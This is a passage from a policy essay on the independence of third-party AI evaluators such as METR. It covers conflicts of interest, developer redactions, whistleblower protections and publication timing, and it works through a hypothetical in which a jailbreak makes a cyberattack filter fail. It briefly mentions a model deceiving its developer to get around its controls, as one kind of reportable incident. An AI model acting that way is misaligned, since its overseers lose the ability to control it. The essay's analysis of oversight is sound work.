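Gyges's most serious objection is about social ties. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and that the same rule should apply to relationships between the two organisations' managers.

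The comparison between evaluators and auditors is fair. In 2016, the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its partners had become too close to clients, one through a friendship and the other through a romance.

METR also has ties to OpenAI. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That matters, but readers would still want to know when discussions about the board seat began.

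Gyges also objects to METR's size, its free tokens and its lack of power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could make METR leave, which a bank can't do to its government supervisors.

Some evidence suggests that this dependence affects METR's work. METR stood by its Frontier Risk Report but acknowledged in it that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the project. This need was one reason METR let companies withdraw without public notice. METR also challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

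The list of assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* supports the same conclusion. The assessments METR carried out without a company's involvement covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR needs the developer's permission to study a closed model before launch.

The best reply to Gyges is that METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In its November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR also kept all its conclusions in the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic announced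 that METR's embedded team could publish without the company's approval.

These examples make it unlikely that METR simply writes what Anthropic wants. They are weaker evidence that friendship has no influence, because METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important question in both reviews. An honest evaluator would agree if the risk was low, but an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a friend would agree too.

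Gyges's argument about tokens is partly right. METR can't test a company's model without using that company's tokens, so accepting them for an evaluation is hardly a gift. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and would have to buy them if a company stopped supplying them. Free tokens can be worth a lot of money, as the theft of METR's key showed. METR could remove most of this conflict by paying for the tokens it uses outside evaluations.

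The argument about METR's donors is more speculative. Gyges traces $10 million from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, through a programme at the RAND Corporation to METR, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR. A donor's stake in an AI company could be a real conflict of interest, but critics should establish it from share records or the donor's own disclosures, not from a chain of grants.

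Replacing METR would not necessarily produce a more independent evaluator. Accenture has fewer of these social ties, as far as anyone knows, but much closer commercial ties to Anthropic. A government institute would have more authority but would probably recruit from the same small group of experts.

METR could answer much of the criticism by keeping people off an assessment if they have a partner, housemate or close friend at the company, or worked there in the past year. If that excluded a third of its 35 employees from work on Anthropic, about 23 would remain, although some of them work in operations or policy. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would be cheap compared with the assessments, and an outside reviewer could check relationships that METR can't reasonably describe in a public report.

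## How can confidentiality be kept from hiding a danger?

Mira's contract forbids her to use or disclose evaluation results. This keeps her from betting on a flaw in Ostler's safeguards or tipping off a hedge fund, but it also keeps her from warning anyone about the flaw, even a public health agency. Banks seldom have this problem, because a banker who keeps quiet about a merger rarely puts anyone in danger.

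Developers and evaluators can write separate rules for profiting from results and for removing them from reports. An evaluator's staff should never profit from an unpublished result, however minor, but a developer should need a specific reason to remove a result from the evaluator's report.

### Why developers want to see reports first

A report that explains how to get past a safeguard helps anyone who wants to do so. Anthropic cites this risk and the commercial value of details about computing and training as reasons for showing evaluators information that it can't release. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) called it "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal their secrets. Without this check, developers would probably share less, and evaluators would know less about the models.

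Evaluators also make mistakes. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier versions of their report. They spent six days there instead of the planned two.

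### What critics fear

A company with the right to approve a report can block it without openly refusing, for example by taking three weeks to comment on a report that is due in two. An evaluator who expects an argument over a harsh sentence may also write a milder one, which leaves no deleted text for anyone to find.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to keeping evidence confidential even when the evaluator is completely honest. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant can certify that a company has $3 billion in the bank without publishing its statements, because everyone agrees on how to count money. A verdict that a model is safe depends much more on judgement, so other researchers need to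 see the evidence before they can usefully disagree. This is a good reason to publish measurements, but not to publish a working attack.

### What companies have removed

METR's report on GPT-5, which OpenAI reviewed before its publication in August 2025, is a mild example. METR's Lucas Sato later wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI received on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

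OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 (METR) and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In the June report, METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, but OpenAI could still legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

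A communications team is an odd choice to approve a safety report, because part of its job is to protect the company's reputation. Lawyers and engineers can identify trade secrets without its help.

Some critical findings are published. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and questions. But readers only see the reports that survive a company's review. If a company blocked one report in five, evaluators could still truthfully state in the other four that the review had changed nothing important.

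A review can also become less critical before publication for good reasons. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version raised nine minor and three significant ones. By then, Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report. But someone who read only the remaining issues would think Anthropic's original draft was better than it was. Evaluators could avoid this by listing the resolved issues in an appendix.

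In the same review, METR assessed Anthropic's cuts to its risk report. It considered how much was missing, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two organisations. METR found the cuts justified on balance. At its suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some of the missing material.

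Counting redactions can make a document look more open than it is, because the count misses evidence that was never included. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that outsiders couldn't see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

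METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which the company redacted heavily, is a harder case. Some of the cuts were difficult even to describe without revealing what was missing. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it (METR), so outside researchers' interpretations would have been especially useful.

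METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public August report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

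None of these reports shows OpenAI or Anthropic forcing METR to change a conclusion. The clearer problem is missing evidence.

### Better rules for redaction

A contract should list the only grounds on which a developer can remove text. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that would let a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not merely unfavourable findings. "Commercially sensitive" is too broad, because almost any serious safety failure could hurt sales. It would be safer to write "technical information that would help a competitor build a model".

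California already uses a list like this for the safety documents that developers must publish under its AI law, SB 53. Developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

The evaluator should control the report's text. A developer could ask for deletions but not rewrite sentences, and the evaluator would mark each deletion. The evaluator should also state whether the missing material affects the conclusion and, if possible, whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

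The developer's review needs a deadline, perhaps five working days. If the developer misses it, the evaluator should be free to publish after removing anything that would obviously help an attacker. Without the deadline, a developer with no veto could still delay the report until after the launch.

A neutral person should settle disputes over whether a passage fits one of the agreed grounds. Anthropic currently decides this for METR's embedded team, and no AI developer appears to have given the job to anyone else. Both sides could give the job to a retired judge with a technical adviser, whom they would choose and pay before any dispute arises. This person would not decide whether the finding is correct, and would need an entry in the insider register.

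Publication may not be enough if the developer won't fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would wait to add a government body as a last resort, because the possibility might discourage companies from volunteering for assessments now. That worry is reasonable, but the board may have approved the launch that concerns the evaluator, so a contract should name a government contact from the start, even if only for imminent threats and suspected crimes.

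### A failed filter ten days before launch

Suppose Saltmarsh tests another Ostler model in June 2027. On Monday 7 June, a tester finds that Ostler's filter for cyberattack requests fails in 30 of 100 attempts when the user hides the request in a long document. Ostler's draft system card gives a failure rate of 1%. Ostler plans to launch on 17 June but can't repair the filter until 1 July, and it wants Saltmarsh to publish nothing before then.

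Saltmarsh tells Ostler's head of safety on Monday and sends a draft report that evening. Ostler has until the following Monday to comment, but replies on Thursday with three requests:

| What Ostler wants to remove | Its reason | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% failure rate | It would encourage attackers | Saltmarsh refuses, and the neutral person agrees |
| How to hide the request | It would tell attackers what to do | Saltmarsh removes it until the repair |
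| How Ostler trained the filter | It would help competitors | Saltmarsh removes it and notes that the conclusion doesn't depend on it |

Ostler has a point about the failure rate, since more people will look for the flaw if they know that the filter often fails. But the public can't use the model before 17 June, so they have nothing to attack until then. Publication is risky only because Ostler intends to launch with a broken filter, and it could avoid the risk by waiting two weeks.

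The head of safety refuses to postpone the launch, so on Friday Saltmarsh's director takes the matter to Ostler's board. The board could delay the model or launch it without the features an attacker would need, but it does neither. On Tuesday 15 June, Saltmarsh sends the full report, including the hiding technique, to the government institute named in the contract. That evening, after the stock market closes, Saltmarsh publishes the redacted version.

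Saltmarsh can't make Ostler delay the launch. But customers and officials now know about the filter two days before the model comes out, and Ostler can't quietly publish its 1% figure. Ostler could choose a different evaluator next time, a weakness that no contract for a voluntary test can remove.

### Reports that a contract can't forbid

Some laws protect a person who reports a problem even if a contract requires silence. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also protects people who aren't employees. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million to settle charges that it had asked clients to sign agreements barring them from contacting the SEC on their own initiative.

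An outside evaluator should therefore be covered too, but only for reports of possible securities violations. A company could commit one by telling investors that a filter works when it knows the filter doesn't, but the broken filter alone is not a violation.

Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements under these rules, in a complaint that became public in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, so a waiver would remove a strong reason to come forward. Two months earlier, OpenAI drew criticism for exit agreements under which former employees could lose their vested equity if they disparaged the company.

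OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had pressed OpenAI over the agreements, introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers, but it does not appear to have passed.

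California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report certain dangers, as well as those who report violations of the law. A developer can't use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It can't retaliate against the employee for making such a report. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

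The law probably doesn't protect outside evaluators. It defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ostler's own testers would qualify, but Mira works for Saltmarsh. An earlier draft of the bill included contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators removed them.

Other laws fill part of this gap. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields contractors and employees from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that a listed company's contractors may not retaliate against their own employees for reporting suspected shareholder fraud. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and self-employed people, and since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the EU's AI Act.

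All of these laws apply only to suspected violations, so a tester who finds that a model is dangerous but legal needs an exception in the contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts let individual evaluators report serious safety risks to the authorities, and protect them from retaliation by the developer and their own employer.

### Incident reports and court orders

California's SB 53 requires developers themselves to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents.

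Few test results count as incidents, however, because most of the definition requires actual harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Ostler would not have to report its broken filter as an incident until someone used the model to do enormous damage.

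A court can order an evaluator to hand over confidential results, and OpenAI's contract extracts allow for this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts require the evaluator to tell the developer about such an order, where the law permits, and to ask for confidential treatment of sensitive material. This protects secrets without hiding them from the judge. But a court usually gets involved only after someone has sued or opened an investigation, which may be long after the launch.

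Legislators can ask for evidence sooner. After White refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR assessment, Byrne (2026) asked Anthropic the same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, to provide it in confidence by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee.

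That is a sensible compromise in principle, because the committee could check whether the cuts hid anything alarming without helping Anthropic's competitors. Its members and staff would hold confidential information about a listed company, so they would need a register and a ban on trading the shares. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents but have little practical power to enforce an order against an American company.

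### How quickly should evaluators publish?

Prompt publication reduces both the risk of insider trading and the risk that the public won't hear about a danger. Once everyone can read that Ostler's filter fails, Mira can't profit from knowing it first. Saltmarsh published on 15 June, so people with inside knowledge had an advantage for eight days. If it had waited until 1 July, they would have had that advantage for 24 days.

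The published version must be specific for this to work. If Saltmarsh had mentioned only "concerns about a safeguard", insiders would still have known whether the filter failed once or 300 times in 1,000 attempts, and could have traded on that knowledge.

Quarterly reports, which Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, are too slow for serious findings. If findings arrive evenly through the quarter, they will wait about 45 days on average. Evaluators should publish urgent findings as soon as the developer's review ends. Routine findings can wait for a fixed date, so that readers can't infer anything from the report's timing.

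Publishing quickly creates a security risk when people can already use the model and the developer hasn't fixed the flaw. If Ostler's model had been on sale when Saltmarsh found the problem, even the bare failure rate might have sent thousands of people looking for it. In that case, Saltmarsh should give Ostler a short, fixed time to repair the filter, and publish the failure rate when that time is up, whether or not Ostler has finished. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days. AI developers can often act faster because the model runs on their own servers. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it. Until the evaluator publishes, its staff have a valuable secret, so the ban on trading and betting has to stay in place.

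Instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret even after the deadline, but the evaluator can still publish how often the model provided them and how much they would have helped a novice.
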